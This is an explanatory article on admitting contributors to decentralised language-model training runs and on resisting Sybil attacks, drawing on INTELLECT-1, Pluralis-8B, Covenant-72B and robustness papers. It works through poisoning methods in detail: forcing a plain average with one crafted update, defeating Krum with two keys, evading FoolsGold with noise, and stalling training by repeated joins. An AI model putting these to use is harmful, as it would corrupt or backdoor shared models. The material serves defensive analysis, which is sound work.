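# Sybil resistance and contributor admission in open model training runs

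## Who contributes to an open training run, and what they can do

Companies usually train large language models in data centres, on thousands of identical chips that one operator controls. A handful of projects instead train a shared model over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many separate parties. A contributor is a party that supplies computation to such a run, and the organiser is the company or group that starts the run and sets its rules. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest of these runs used roughly a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest models of the time, and that the computation used in such runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020.

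Contributors range from firms to people known only by a nickname. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, ran on machines from 30 providers. The list of thanks in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) includes Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis alongside "kiteman" and "washout_segment_0b". Pluralis-8B, a run by the company Pluralis Research, used 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run's 40 days. The coordinator, the software that keeps the list of participants and assigns work, identifies contributors only by cryptographic keys or accounts, and counts each of these identities as one contributor. One party may hold several identities, and a key doesn't show which other keys its owner has.

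### One round of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In a data centre, each machine computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on its batch of text, and the machines average their gradients after every step. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculated that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over 60-megabit-per-second links would take about 5,000 years.

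Internet runs therefore exchange results rarely. The method behind INTELLECT-1, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), repeats one loop:

1. Every contributor starts from the same copy of the model, with weights $\theta$.
2. Contributor $i$ trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps and arrives at weights $\theta_i$.
3. It sends the difference, $\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i$. This is the pseudo-gradient, the change to the model that the contributor proposes.
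4. Aggregation combines the proposals of all $k$ contributors, here by a plain average: $\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Delta_i$.
5. An "outer" optimiser uses $\Delta$ to move the shared weights, everyone takes the new version, and the next round begins.

This is data-parallel training, in which each contributor has the whole model and part of the data. In INTELLECT-1, each node trained locally for 100 steps before averaging, which took about 38 minutes on a machine with eight H100 chips. The averaging took about two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States and up to about ten when they spanned three continents.

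Nobody else observes those 38 minutes. The contributor sends back a list of ten billion numbers, which does not show whether they trained on the assigned data, trained on something else or made the numbers up. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) raised the same problem for ordinary gradients in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The other machines could check the computation by repeating it, but then there would be no point in dividing the work.

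In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, the work can be split between generating answers and updating the model. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each task, a scoring rule compares them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. Generating rollouts takes more machine time than computing the update, so an organiser can give that work to contributors and compute the update on separate machines. Prime Intellect did this in INTELLECT-2, where, according to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part and generating rollouts used four times as much computation as training. Contributors don't need the newest weights, and in this kind of training their copy is often two to five steps old.

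An attacker can alter the weights more directly with a pseudo-gradient than with a rollout, because a pseudo-gradient goes straight into them. A rollout is text that someone can read, and can grade if the task has a known answer. It affects the weights only through a computation that the contributor does not perform.

### Sybil attacks, Byzantine faults and free-riding

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from the identities it presents. Systems that cannot rely on any one machine often give the same job to several and compare the results. If one party holds several of the chosen identities, it receives the job several times and can submit matching results. In a training run, a Sybil attack is one party posing as many contributors to gain influence or reward it would not get as a single contributor.

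Registering many keys is a Sybil attack only if it gives the owner an advantage that a single key would not. Someone who registers a separate key for each of ten machines, and is paid for the work those machines do, gains nothing from the split. But if each key also gets a vote on whose work is valid, that person has ten votes, and the same ten keys become a Sybil attack. Douceur showed that a large system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot rule out such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions.

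A Byzantine fault, by contrast, is one participant misbehaving in any way, with or without malice. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes and skewed data samples as well as deliberate sabotage. Research on Byzantine faults assumes that up to $f$ of $n$ participants are faulty and examines how large $f$ can be before a method fails. It treats $f$ as given, but a Sybil attacker can increase $f$ by registering more keys. A guarantee that holds only while few participants are faulty is therefore only as strong as the rule that limits how many keys one party can have.

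Free-riding means claiming pay for work not done, for instance by copying another contributor's pseudo-gradient. A free-rider needs only one identity and has no wish to harm the model, since the pay stops if the run does. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a check, partly aimed at copying, that gives contributors a negative score if their submission improves the model more on random data than on the data assigned to them. The categories can overlap. A party that sends one honest update under fifty keys is free-riding on forty-nine of them, and under a plain average it also gives that update fifty times its proper weight.

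### What "permissionless" leaves open

A permissionless run is one that anyone may join without approval if they meet its technical and financial conditions. A run can be open source without being permissionless, because "open source" describes what the organiser publishes. Prime Intellect released the model, intermediate checkpoints, training data and software from INTELLECT-1, but Lidin and colleagues class the run among those with whitelisted participants, whom the organiser had to accept.

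"Trustless" is an even looser term. It usually means that the system does not rely on contributors' good faith because something checks them, but whatever does the checking may itself require a great deal of trust. Avraham and colleagues use the word for a run in which a central service, the Authorizer, decides who gets in, and they describe this service as a single authority for admission and trust.

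Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, a survey of systems in which many parties train a model without pooling their data, sort them by who may take part: anybody (permissionless), a club of organisations that vet each other (consortium), or those whom a central authority has authorised (permissioned). One label per system is too coarse for training runs, because an organiser can refuse someone at four separate points:

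- Registering an identity. The run, or the blockchain beneath it, may record any new key, or it may first ask for a fee or the organiser's consent.
- Joining the run. A registered identity can still fail a hardware test or find the places full. In Pluralis-8B any machine could ask to join, after which the Authorizer ran its checks, put the machine in a queue and issued a signed credential.
- Having work count in the model. In Covenant-72B, a run with open entry, an average of 24.4 contributors were active in each round and the work of 16.9 entered the model.
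- Being paid. A run may pay for all submitted work, or only for work that passes a test. It may also pay nothing: Jaghouar and colleagues call INTELLECT-1's providers "compute sponsors".

Registering and joining together make up admission. The decision on whose work counts is selection, and it comes round again every time.

A run can be open to anyone at registration and still be restrictive when it selects updates. Suppose a run registers any key for free and lets every key download the model and submit updates. Ten people register one key each, and an eleventh party registers ninety, which gives it 90 percent of the identities. In each round a validator, a node that scores the work, tests every submission on text that the contributors have not seen and averages the best five. If the eleventh party's keys send noise while the others train properly, none of its updates are averaged into the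 model.

If the run instead avoids the work of scoring by drawing its five updates at random from the list of keys, on average 4.5 of the five will come from the eleventh party. The ninety keys, which were worthless under scoring, become decisive even though the conditions of entry have not changed.

### What an attacker may want

Which point matters depends on the attacker's aim. The crudest aim is to spoil the run by pushing the weights so far off that the model becomes useless. A subtler one is to plant a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model otherwise works as expected. Rangwala and colleagues warn that such updates can be subtle and that ordinary cryptographic verification may not reveal them. A valid signature proves who sent an update but not what the update does. Using many identities for this purpose predates the large internet runs. *Mitigating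 Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports that the defences of the time failed against it, and proposes one based on the similarity between participants' contributions.

Other attackers want money. If a run pays per identity, or pays for work that it does not check well, an attacker can earn more by adding identities and may prefer to leave the model unharmed. Where participants check one another, attackers may also try to outvote the honest checkers. Extra identities are most useful for this, since voting needs no graphics card unless the rules require one. Controlling the checking also helps with the other aims, because the attacker can approve its own bad updates and claims for pay.

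The last aim is to copy the model, which selection does not prevent. A contributor to a data-parallel run receives the full weights before doing any work, so a single identity that manages to join is enough, even if every update it sends is discarded. How much this matters depends on the organiser's plans. Stealing INTELLECT-1 would have been pointless because Prime Intellect planned to publish it. Pluralis Research wants a model's value to stay with those who trained it, and it splits the weights so that each contributor holds only one part. A thief would then have to collect several parts, and having several identities might help.

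### Why one attacker can be enough

It is tempting to think that a single bad contributor among many gets diluted. Under a plain average this is false. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one participant can force any weighted sum of the proposals, provided its own weight is not zero, to come out at whatever value it likes. Let $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$ be the honest proposals and $U$ the result that the attacker wants. It sends

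$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i .$$

The honest proposals cancel in the sum of all $n$ proposals, which leaves $nU$, so the average is $U$. For a single weight, if four honest contributors propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and the attacker wants the average to be −10, it sends 5 × (−10) − 4 = −54, because the honest proposals add up to 4. With 99 honest contributors proposing about 1 each, it would send roughly −1,099. Adding honest contributors doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can send a number that is larger in magnitude.

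The proof makes two assumptions. One is that the attacker sees the other proposals before sending its own. This may not hold in practice, but the attack barely depends on it. A contributor that trains honestly for a round can estimate fairly well what the others will send, and use that estimate to get close to $U$. If it only wants to wreck the model, it doesn't need an estimate.

One identity can dictate the average only if its update can be as large as it likes. If the rules shrink every update to a length of at most $c$, replacing one honest update with a hostile one moves the average of $n$ updates by no more than $2c/n$, which is a tenth of $c$ with 20 contributors. Covenant-72B has a similar rule that scales each update relative to the median length. An attacker can still do harm under a cap, since small pushes in the same direction may add up over thousands of rounds.

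Without a cap or a test of each update, the organiser has only cruder remedies. It can go back to a saved copy of the model, as Prime Intellect did when four of INTELLECT-1's twelve nodes dropped out at once. But an attacker still in the run can attack again in the next round, and an expelled one can return under a new key if keys are free. A run that takes a plain average of all the updates it receives effectively has no control over what enters the model. The organiser then has to keep out every attacker at registration and joining, which is far harder than keeping attackers in the minority.

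Better aggregation rules than averaging can tolerate some hostile participants, so the number of identities an attacker holds begins to matter. Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule that picks the one proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It withstands one hostile participant but fails against two, and a single party with two keys can play both parts. The first sends a proposal so remote that it drags the centre of all the proposals far from the honest ones. The second sends exactly that centre, which the rule selects because it has the smallest total.

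## How many identities turn into influence

The safety of a run depends on how many keys a party can get and how much weight each key carries. Douceur examined the first question for peer-to-peer networks in 2002, and the second is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

### What Douceur proved

In Douceur's model, an honest machine has to decide which identities to accept, and it knows the parties behind them only through their messages. The model is easier to defend than the real internet because messages always arrive within a fixed time and nobody can block anybody else. A defence that fails there will also fail under worse conditions. The machine can learn about a new identity from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from identities it has already accepted.

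An authority solves the problem if it gives each party only one identity, though it may not look like an authority. Douceur's examples include a storage system that recognised machines partly by their IP addresses and a platform that relied on keys built into the hardware. Both depended on whoever issued the addresses or keys. A change elsewhere can undo such an arrangement without anyone noticing. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer addressing system, would remove much of the central control over addresses that the storage system relied on.

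Without an authority, two identities can show that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. For example, a machine checking them might ask each to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. If the weakest participant the machine accepts has resources $r$, an attacker with resources $R$ can do the work of $\lfloor R/r \rfloor$ participants and so pass as that many. A test of resources can therefore at best limit an attacker to a number of identities proportional to its resources, which for a strong attacker is always more than one.

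Even that requires testing all identities at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker that passes under one key at ten o'clock can use the same machine to pass under another at eleven, and so on indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can send each identity a large random file and keep asking for excerpts, which forces the attacker to keep a full disk for every key. But honest participants also have to keep their disks full, and can't use them for anything else.

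Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. If $q$ vouchers are enough, an attacker with $q$ accepted identities can approve as many more as it wants. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain extra identities if the honest machines test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 100 honest machines and a newcomer needs ten vouchers. The attacker shows a different key to each group of ten, one group after another, and gets ten identities, each with ten honest vouchers. A system that tolerates faults in a third of its identities would then tolerate faults in only a thirtieth of its parties.

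Douceur concluded that a system can do without an authority only if participants have nearly equal resources, all of them test identities at the same time, and more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are failures in the whole system. He considered none of these conditions realistic on a large scale.

### Which premises hold for graphics cards

Douceur's argument about puzzles and disks also applies to graphics cards. The premise that participants have nearly equal resources clearly fails. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer cards, while INTELLECT-1 had machines with eight H100 chips each. If one consumer card is enough to join, the owner of a thousand cards can have a thousand identities. Raising the minimum to eight H100s reduces the number of identities that a cluster of a given size can support, but it also shuts out most people who contribute from home, so the attacker's share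 of the remaining identities may well rise. Attackers can also rent cards by the hour, so their resources have no fixed size.

Testing identities simultaneously is easier in training than in Douceur's networks. A speed test given when each key joins has the flaw he described, because one card can pass it for many keys in turn. A training round, however, opens and closes for everyone at about the same time. If each key must return its own work in that window, ten keys need roughly ten times the computation of one. The test also requires no extra work from honest contributors, who joined to do that training anyway.

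A round tests resources only if someone can tell real work from fake work and from copies. Douceur noticed a similar problem with puzzles, where a party that receives several can merge them into one and solve them all with the work of solving one. The tester can catch this by comparing the solutions. In training, a contributor can similarly submit one update under many keys, which Covenant-72B's check on the assigned data is partly meant to catch. A contributor may also run fewer training steps than asked and spread one card over several keys. A validator would notice this only if the score depends strongly on the number of steps.

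Keys built into graphics cards would bring back an authority, the manufacturer. They could prove that two identities run on different cards, but not that the cards have different owners.

At best, open entry can limit the number of identities a party holds in proportion to the computing power it uses at one time, and only while the checks on the work are good.

### Shares and splitting

Let $n$ be the number of honest identities and $a$ the attacker's. The attacker's share is $f = a/(n+a)$, and solving for $a$ gives

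$$a = \frac{f\,n}{1-f} .$$

With 20 honest identities, an attacker needs 10 identities to hold a third of the total, 20 to hold half and 180 to hold nine tenths. The required number is proportional to $n$, so a run with few contributors is cheap to dominate even if each identity is expensive. The attacker's share also grows when honest contributors leave. If an attacker had held six identities alongside the twelve nodes of INTELLECT-1, the loss of four of those nodes would have raised the attacker's share from 33 to 43 percent.

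The formula assumes that attackers join in addition to the honest participants. If a run has only 20 places, ten attacker identities take up half of them, provided they get in before the places fill.

What a share of the identities is worth depends on how the run weights them. Suppose that an identity with resources $r$ gets influence $r^c$, where the run's rules determine $c$. A party that divides resources $R$ equally over $k$ identities then has a total influence of

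$$k\left(\frac{R}{k}\right)^{c} = k^{1-c}\,R^{c} .$$

Splitting into $k$ identities multiplies an attacker's influence by $k^{1-c}$. This increases its influence when $c < 1$, has no effect when $c = 1$, and reduces its influence when $c > 1$. For example, 20 honest contributors might have one card each, while an attacker has 16 cards that it can put behind one key or sixteen.

| Influence of an identity | Attacker's share with one key | With sixteen keys |
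|---|---|---|
| Equal for all ($c = 0$) | 5% | 44% |
| Square root of its cards ($c = 1/2$) | 17% | 44% |
| Proportional to its cards ($c = 1$) | 44% | 44% |
| Square of its cards ($c = 2$) | 93% | 44% |

The last column is the same throughout because sixteen one-card keys look exactly like sixteen honest contributors. A square root chosen to restrain the largest participants affects only those who don't split their cards across several keys. Squaring removes the reason to split, but it gives the owner of the biggest machine nearly all the influence over the run and encourages honest contributors to merge.

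*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) classifies the same rules for the related problem of dividing a blockchain's payments among the parties that maintain it. Square-root rewards are open to Sybil attacks. Squared rewards resist them but encourage pooling, and proportional rewards resist both Sybil attacks and pooling. According to *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022), only the proportional rule does this while distributing the whole reward, never paying a negative amount and treating equal participants alike. The reward exponent in Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, is a value of $c$.

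Proportional weighting makes extra keys pointless, but it does not weaken a party that really has 44 percent of the computing power. It also requires a resource that the run measures for itself. Plain averaging, the first row of the table, gives every update equal weight. A common variant weights each update by the amount of data its sender claims to have used, but *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* points out that a sender can inflate this number by cloning its data.

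### Random committees

Some systems let a few randomly chosen participants check the work of a round, as Psyche, a training network from the company Nous Research, does with its witnesses. If the pool is large, an attacker with a share $p$ of it wins a majority of $m$ seats (an odd number) with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{m-i} .$$

For $p = 0.3$ and five seats, the attacker has a 13.2 percent chance of taking exactly three seats, a 2.8 percent chance of taking four and a 0.2 percent chance of taking all five, so the chance of a majority is about 16 percent. The chance is slightly lower in a small pool, at 14 percent if nine of 30 identities are hostile.

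| Attacker's share | Identities needed beside 1,000 honest ones | Majority of 5 seats | Majority of 21 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 250 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 429 | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 667 | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

These are the odds for a single draw. If the run draws a new committee of five each round, an attacker with 30 percent has an 83 percent chance of controlling at least one committee within ten rounds, and can behave well until then. The harm depends on what a committee can do in one round. Wrongly approving one payment is a small loss, but approving one unlimited update could ruin the weights.

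Larger committees help a great deal against an attacker with a small share of the pool, but they don't help against one with half. Requiring four votes out of five for approval cuts the attacker's chance of forcing a bad result through from 16 to 3 percent. But it also lets the attacker block a good result with only two seats, and the attacker gets at least two in 47 percent of draws.

Agreement protocols in which every member votes don't depend on random selection, but they also rely on a fixed membership. One standard family is safe as long as fewer than a third of the validators are faulty. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a proposal for decentralised training, notes that this condition no longer protects a network where anyone can create identities.

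### Why robust aggregation needs a limit on identities

The median shows both the strength and the limit of aggregation rules that improve on the average. Attacking keys have little effect on it while they are fewer than half of the total, but at half or more the attacker can set its value. In the earlier example, an attacker's −54 beside honest proposals of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 dragged the average to −10, but the median is still 1.0. With three attacking keys, the median is 0.9, still an honest value. With four it lies halfway between −54 and 0.9, and with five it is −54.

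*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) is the usual source for the median, which a run takes separately for each weight, and the related trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, chooses the proposal closest to its nearest neighbours. Ignoring more distant proposals prevents one absurd proposal from distorting the choice. Someone must set the expected number of attackers, $f$, in advance, and Krum works only if the total number of proposals exceeds $2f + 2$.

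A rule's breakdown point is the largest share of bad participants it can tolerate. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) includes this limit in its definition of a robust rule. Below the breakdown point, the error must shrink in proportion to the share of bad participants, and with none of them the rule must return the exact average. The definition gives no guarantee above the breakdown point. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) likewise assumes that fewer than half of the machines are faulty.

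In practice the limit can be lower than a half. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with ten honest machines, each holding images of a different handwritten digit, and between one and nine attackers that reversed the sign of their updates. Training broke down before the attackers made up a quarter of the total, so three attackers at most were enough. When everyone has different data, honest updates differ widely, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. Contributors to a language model usually draw on the same large collection of text, so their updates should differ less, but it would be rash to assume that training can tolerate attackers all the way up to half.

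An organiser that sets $f = 5$ in Krum has thus made an assumption about admission, and if keys are free, nothing supports it.

### FoolsGold and the similarity of Sybils

FoolsGold, the defence that *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* proposed in 2018, was an early attempt to do without a limit on the number of attackers. Its premise is that keys with a common owner pursue a common aim, so their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. The method works as follows:

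1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. It compares these sums in pairs by their direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Comparing lengths would be useless because an attacker can change them freely.
3. It gives each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else. A correction softens the penalty for honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil.
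4. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes them towards the extremes. With the default setting, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

The last step exists because small weights add up. Without it, an attacker with 990 keys overwhelmed the defence.

In the FoolsGold paper's opening demonstration, ten honest participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, each holding images of a different digit. An attacker joined with images of ones labelled as sevens. With one identity, the attacker made the model read 36 percent of ones as sevens. With two, the rate rose to 96 percent, because they outnumbered the one honest participant who held images of ones. FoolsGold stopped the attack even when the attacker used 990 identities against the ten honest participants. Adding Sybils made detection easier because it produced more pairs of similar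 updates.

The paper describes several ways to get around the defence. A lone attacker's update resembles no one else's, so the defence lets it through, and the authors suggest adding Krum to deal with single attackers. Two Sybils can also add opposite noise to their updates, which makes them look different while their sum stays the same. Comparing only the weights that matter most for the model's output counters this. An attacker who knows the method can still evade it by sending the harmful update only when its keys look sufficiently different from one another. This takes more keys, at least ten for every honest participant who holds data on the targeted class at the most cautious setting reported. Needing that many keys is an obstacle if they are expensive, but not if they are free.

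*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adapts the idea to networks without a central server. *ProDiGy* (2025) points out that robust aggregation treats similar updates as a sign of honesty, while Sybil defences treat them as a sign of collusion. An attacker can exploit either assumption. This conflict is especially awkward for language models, because honest contributors start each round from the same weights and train on similar text, so their updates may well point in similar directions. In the 2018 tests, FoolsGold kept the attack below one percent even when participants had identically distributed data, but those tests used small image classifiers and a narrow attack.

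### A gate for hospitals

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared such defences with an identity check. They split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a small network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Between two and fifteen Sybils joined from the tenth of 50 rounds. For the identity check, an authority signs a credential for each real hospital's key, and a blockchain registry accepts updates only from keys with a valid credential.

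The hardest Sybils to recognise trained the same way as the hospitals, but on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table gives the average score after 50 rounds. The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and lower values mean the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order.

| Defence | 5 Sybils, 10 hospitals | 10 Sybils, 10 hospitals |
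|---|---|---|
| None (plain weighted average) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Cap on the length of updates | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate, then average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The robust rules worked when a third of the participants were Sybils but failed when half were, even though the experimenters had set each rule to expect the true number of Sybils, up to the limit it allows. FoolsGold still worked because the Sybils all pursued the same reversed goal. It failed in another experiment, where each Sybil sent the same random vector plus its own noise, which made the Sybils' updates less alike than the hospitals'. With only five Sybils, FoolsGold gradually shifted all the weight to them, and the score fell to 0.464. Krum withstood ten Sybils at that noise level but failed when all ten sent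 identical vectors. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose the noise level accordingly.

The cap scaled every update down to the median length of the round. It worked against ten Sybils that sent oversized random vectors but failed against fifteen, because the median length then came from a Sybil's update. Covenant-72B also measures length against the median, so its rule should fail if one party supplies most of the updates.

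With the gate in place, the score stayed at its attack-free level for every number and type of Sybil, and the registry accepted none of their 15,785 submissions. Tertulino and colleagues note that this result holds by construction, because they assumed an honest authority and the software admits only credentialed keys. The blockchain adds a record that outsiders can audit, but ordinary certificates would keep Sybils out equally well. Gaining an extra identity is now as hard as deceiving or corrupting the authority.

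The more informative test concerned real hospitals that turn hostile. When the largest of the ten reversed its labels, the gate followed by an average scored 0.746, while the gate followed by a median scored 0.894. When the two largest did so, the scores were 0.411 and 0.893. The gate keeps attackers in the minority, where the median can limit their influence. Tertulino and colleagues recommend using both.

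The evidence for large training runs is indirect because the network had only 4,225 weights, about 17 million times fewer than Covenant-72B. The main results come from three to five repetitions. The median fails at a half by definition, so that result will hold at any scale, but the scores below a half might be different for a language model.

### One person, one identity

An authority can check a hospital's licence, but a contributor called "kiteman" may have nothing comparable and may not want to give a name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to count people without identifying them. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one, and appears there under a pseudonym that neither the issuer nor other websites can trace.

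Credentials are useful for a training run because the same credential always produces the same pseudonym, so a person whom the organiser expels can't come back under a new key. But the limit is one credential per person from each issuer, so a run that accepts five issuers may admit up to five identities per person. Firms that contribute machines would need some other proof, since the credentials are only for people. A credential also doesn't verify the holder's hardware or honesty.

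The hardest case is an attacker who pays real people for their credentials, because both the people and their documents are genuine. Adler and colleagues list theft and illicit purchase among the threats but do not solve them. One of their points about stolen credentials also applies to bought ones: if holders can easily cancel and replace a credential, a buyer cannot be sure of keeping it. But if replacement is too easy, the limit of one credential per person weakens.

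Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, gave each verified human one account and required members to prove periodically that they were still unique persons. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces how pools of accounts formed on Idena. Some pools were cooperative, but in most a "puppeteer" controlled the accounts and, at best, paid people to keep passing the test. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that by May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6 percent of all entities, controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts and about 48 percent of the rewards. Three of them had about 19 percent of the accounts. The test kept out bots, but it could not show whether the people who passed it made their own decisions.

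*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging such systems by what an attacker pays for a second, third or $n$th identity. By that measure, credentials improve on free keys, because an attacker has to find people, pay them, and pay again whenever the system requires fresh proof. Each additional person might also reveal the scheme.

Idena's puppeteers needed many accounts to dominate their network, but training runs are smaller. An average round of Covenant-72B had 24 active contributors, so an attacker could make up half of the contributors by adding 24 people, or a third by adding 12. The attacker would also have to provide a machine for each identity if every identity must do real training, but would pay only for the people if the identities just vote on others' work.

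The gate in the hospital study could not distinguish a bought credential from any other, so it would admit every one. A buyer with one or two credentials would still be in the minority, and the median withstood a minority. A buyer with ten would match the ten honest hospitals in number, recreating the conditions in which the median fell to 0.186.

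## Approval by the organiser: INTELLECT-1 and Psyche

The hospital study relied on an authority to decide who could join, and the obvious authority for a training run is its organiser. The organiser, or someone it appoints, approves or refuses each identity before admitting it. This is easy to set up and requires neither deposits nor scoring. How well it protects the run depends on whether the organiser checks an institution, an account or a machine.

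### Institutions, accounts and machines

An organiser can limit contributors to institutions it knows. Nous Research used computers from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster to train a 15-billion-parameter language model in 2024, according to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. An attacker can't easily fake companies like these, which are plainly separate parties with contracts and reputations to lose. Vetting them therefore deals with Sybil attacks and gives the organiser someone to hold responsible.

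Other organisers know each contributor only by an account, whose name stays the same from day to day. Jaghouar and colleagues cite two earlier collaborative projects, by Diskin and colleagues in 2021 and Borzunov and colleagues in 2022, in which volunteers logged in with accounts at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Pluralis still uses these accounts. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the contributor's software sends a Hugging Face token, which works like a password for programs, to an authorisation service and gets a place in the run. The token only identifies the contributor and doesn't need permission to read or change anything in the account. All machines that use the same token appear as one contributor on the leaderboard. Each graphics card also has its own cryptographic key, and Pluralis warns that a key already tied to one account won't work under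 another.

These rules stop two accounts from sharing a key, but one person can still open two accounts. Account checks amount to approval only if the organiser decides which valid accounts to accept. The organiser can then ban an account that misbehaves and refuse a new one that has no history.

The organiser can also require contributors to provide machines through its own platform. If its staff then run the training software, contributors supply only money or hardware and cannot alter an update. A person who sponsors ten machines under ten names gains only credit under each name. This arrangement resists Sybil attacks very well, but it decentralises only the funding and supply of hardware.

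### Who ran the machines in INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 had elements of all three arrangements. It ran from 10 October to 22 November 2024 with 30 contributors and at most 14 nodes at once, each with eight H100 chips. Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute through the company's platform, and "later on also more easily with their own hardware". A marketplace for people's own computers was still only planned.

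Prime Intellect probably operated most of the nodes, but Jaghouar and colleagues do not state who did, and this is an inference from a few phrases. They call the contributors sponsors who provided nodes, place the machines in at most eight data centres, and write that "we added new nodes" every few days. This suggests that a sponsor paid for or lent a machine and Prime Intellect's engineers put it to work. However, the phrase "more easily" suggests that contributors could already use their own hardware with some effort, and a company with its own servers might have kept control of them.

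All the nodes shared a private network from the company Tailscale. The administrator of such a network controls which machines can connect, so it also limited who could join the run. Jaghouar and colleagues give other reasons for using it, namely that the software that exchanged updates needed private network addresses and that the network encrypted the traffic. They found that it slowed transfers between continents, and they wanted to replace it with software that works over public addresses. That change would also remove the limit on who could join, unless the organiser added another one.

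Approved contributors were not necessarily identified. The acknowledgements list 26 sponsors, of which five are recognisable organisations: Arcee AI, Autonolas, Hugging Face, Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis. Almost all the others look like nicknames, and ten are handles that begin with "@". Prime Intellect may have known more about these people than it printed, for instance from payments, but the published list can't show that the 30 providers were separate parties. This hardly matters if Prime Intellect ran all the machines, but if sponsors ran some of them, one person with two nicknames could have had two places in the average.

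Arcee AI was a publicly known company, unlike a contributor identified only by a nickname. Atkins, Goddard and colleagues (2024) report in *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* that the company contributed 8,200 hours of H100 time, enough to keep one eight-chip node busy for almost exactly the whole run. That would be 7 percent of the total if all 14 nodes had run from start to finish, but the run began with four, so the true share must be higher. Arcee also helped to fine-tune the finished model, and three of its staff are co-authors of the technical report. A sponsor this closely involved would have had a lot to lose from sabotage.

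### What one bad node could have done

INTELLECT-1 averaged all updates with equal weight, so a single node that sent a large enough false update could have determined the result. To save bandwidth, Jaghouar and colleagues had each node round the numbers in its update to one of 256 levels before sending it, and cut off any that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. This reduced traffic fourfold but did not protect against large false updates, because the software calculated the mean and standard deviation from the numbers being sent. Multiplying every number in an update by a thousand also multiplies the standard deviation by a thousand, so the cut-off does not catch the increase.

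The nodes combined their updates in a ring. For each slice of the model, a node received a running total from its neighbour, added its own numbers and passed the new total on. This saves bandwidth, but no machine holds all the separate updates. A validator would therefore have no complete updates to score, and an organiser couldn't switch to the median or Krum without changing how the nodes communicate. A bad node could also alter the totals it forwarded, changing other contributors' work as well as its own.

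Whenever a new node joined, all the other nodes stopped training for the 30 to 60 minutes it took to download the model and the optimiser's state from an active node. Prime Intellect had also tried letting the others continue while the new node caught up. That worked, but the new node's error rose slightly in its first steps. Because nodes joined only every few days, the company chose the safer method of pausing training.

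With 13 nodes waiting, each pause lost between 52 and 104 chip-hours. That is reasonable for a contributor like Arcee, but not for one that leaves after an hour. Pluralis-8B had about 17 arrivals a day. If it had paused for each of them in turn, as INTELLECT-1 did, training would have stopped for between 8 and 17 hours a day. An attacker could then have stopped training by repeatedly joining and leaving, without sending any bad updates.

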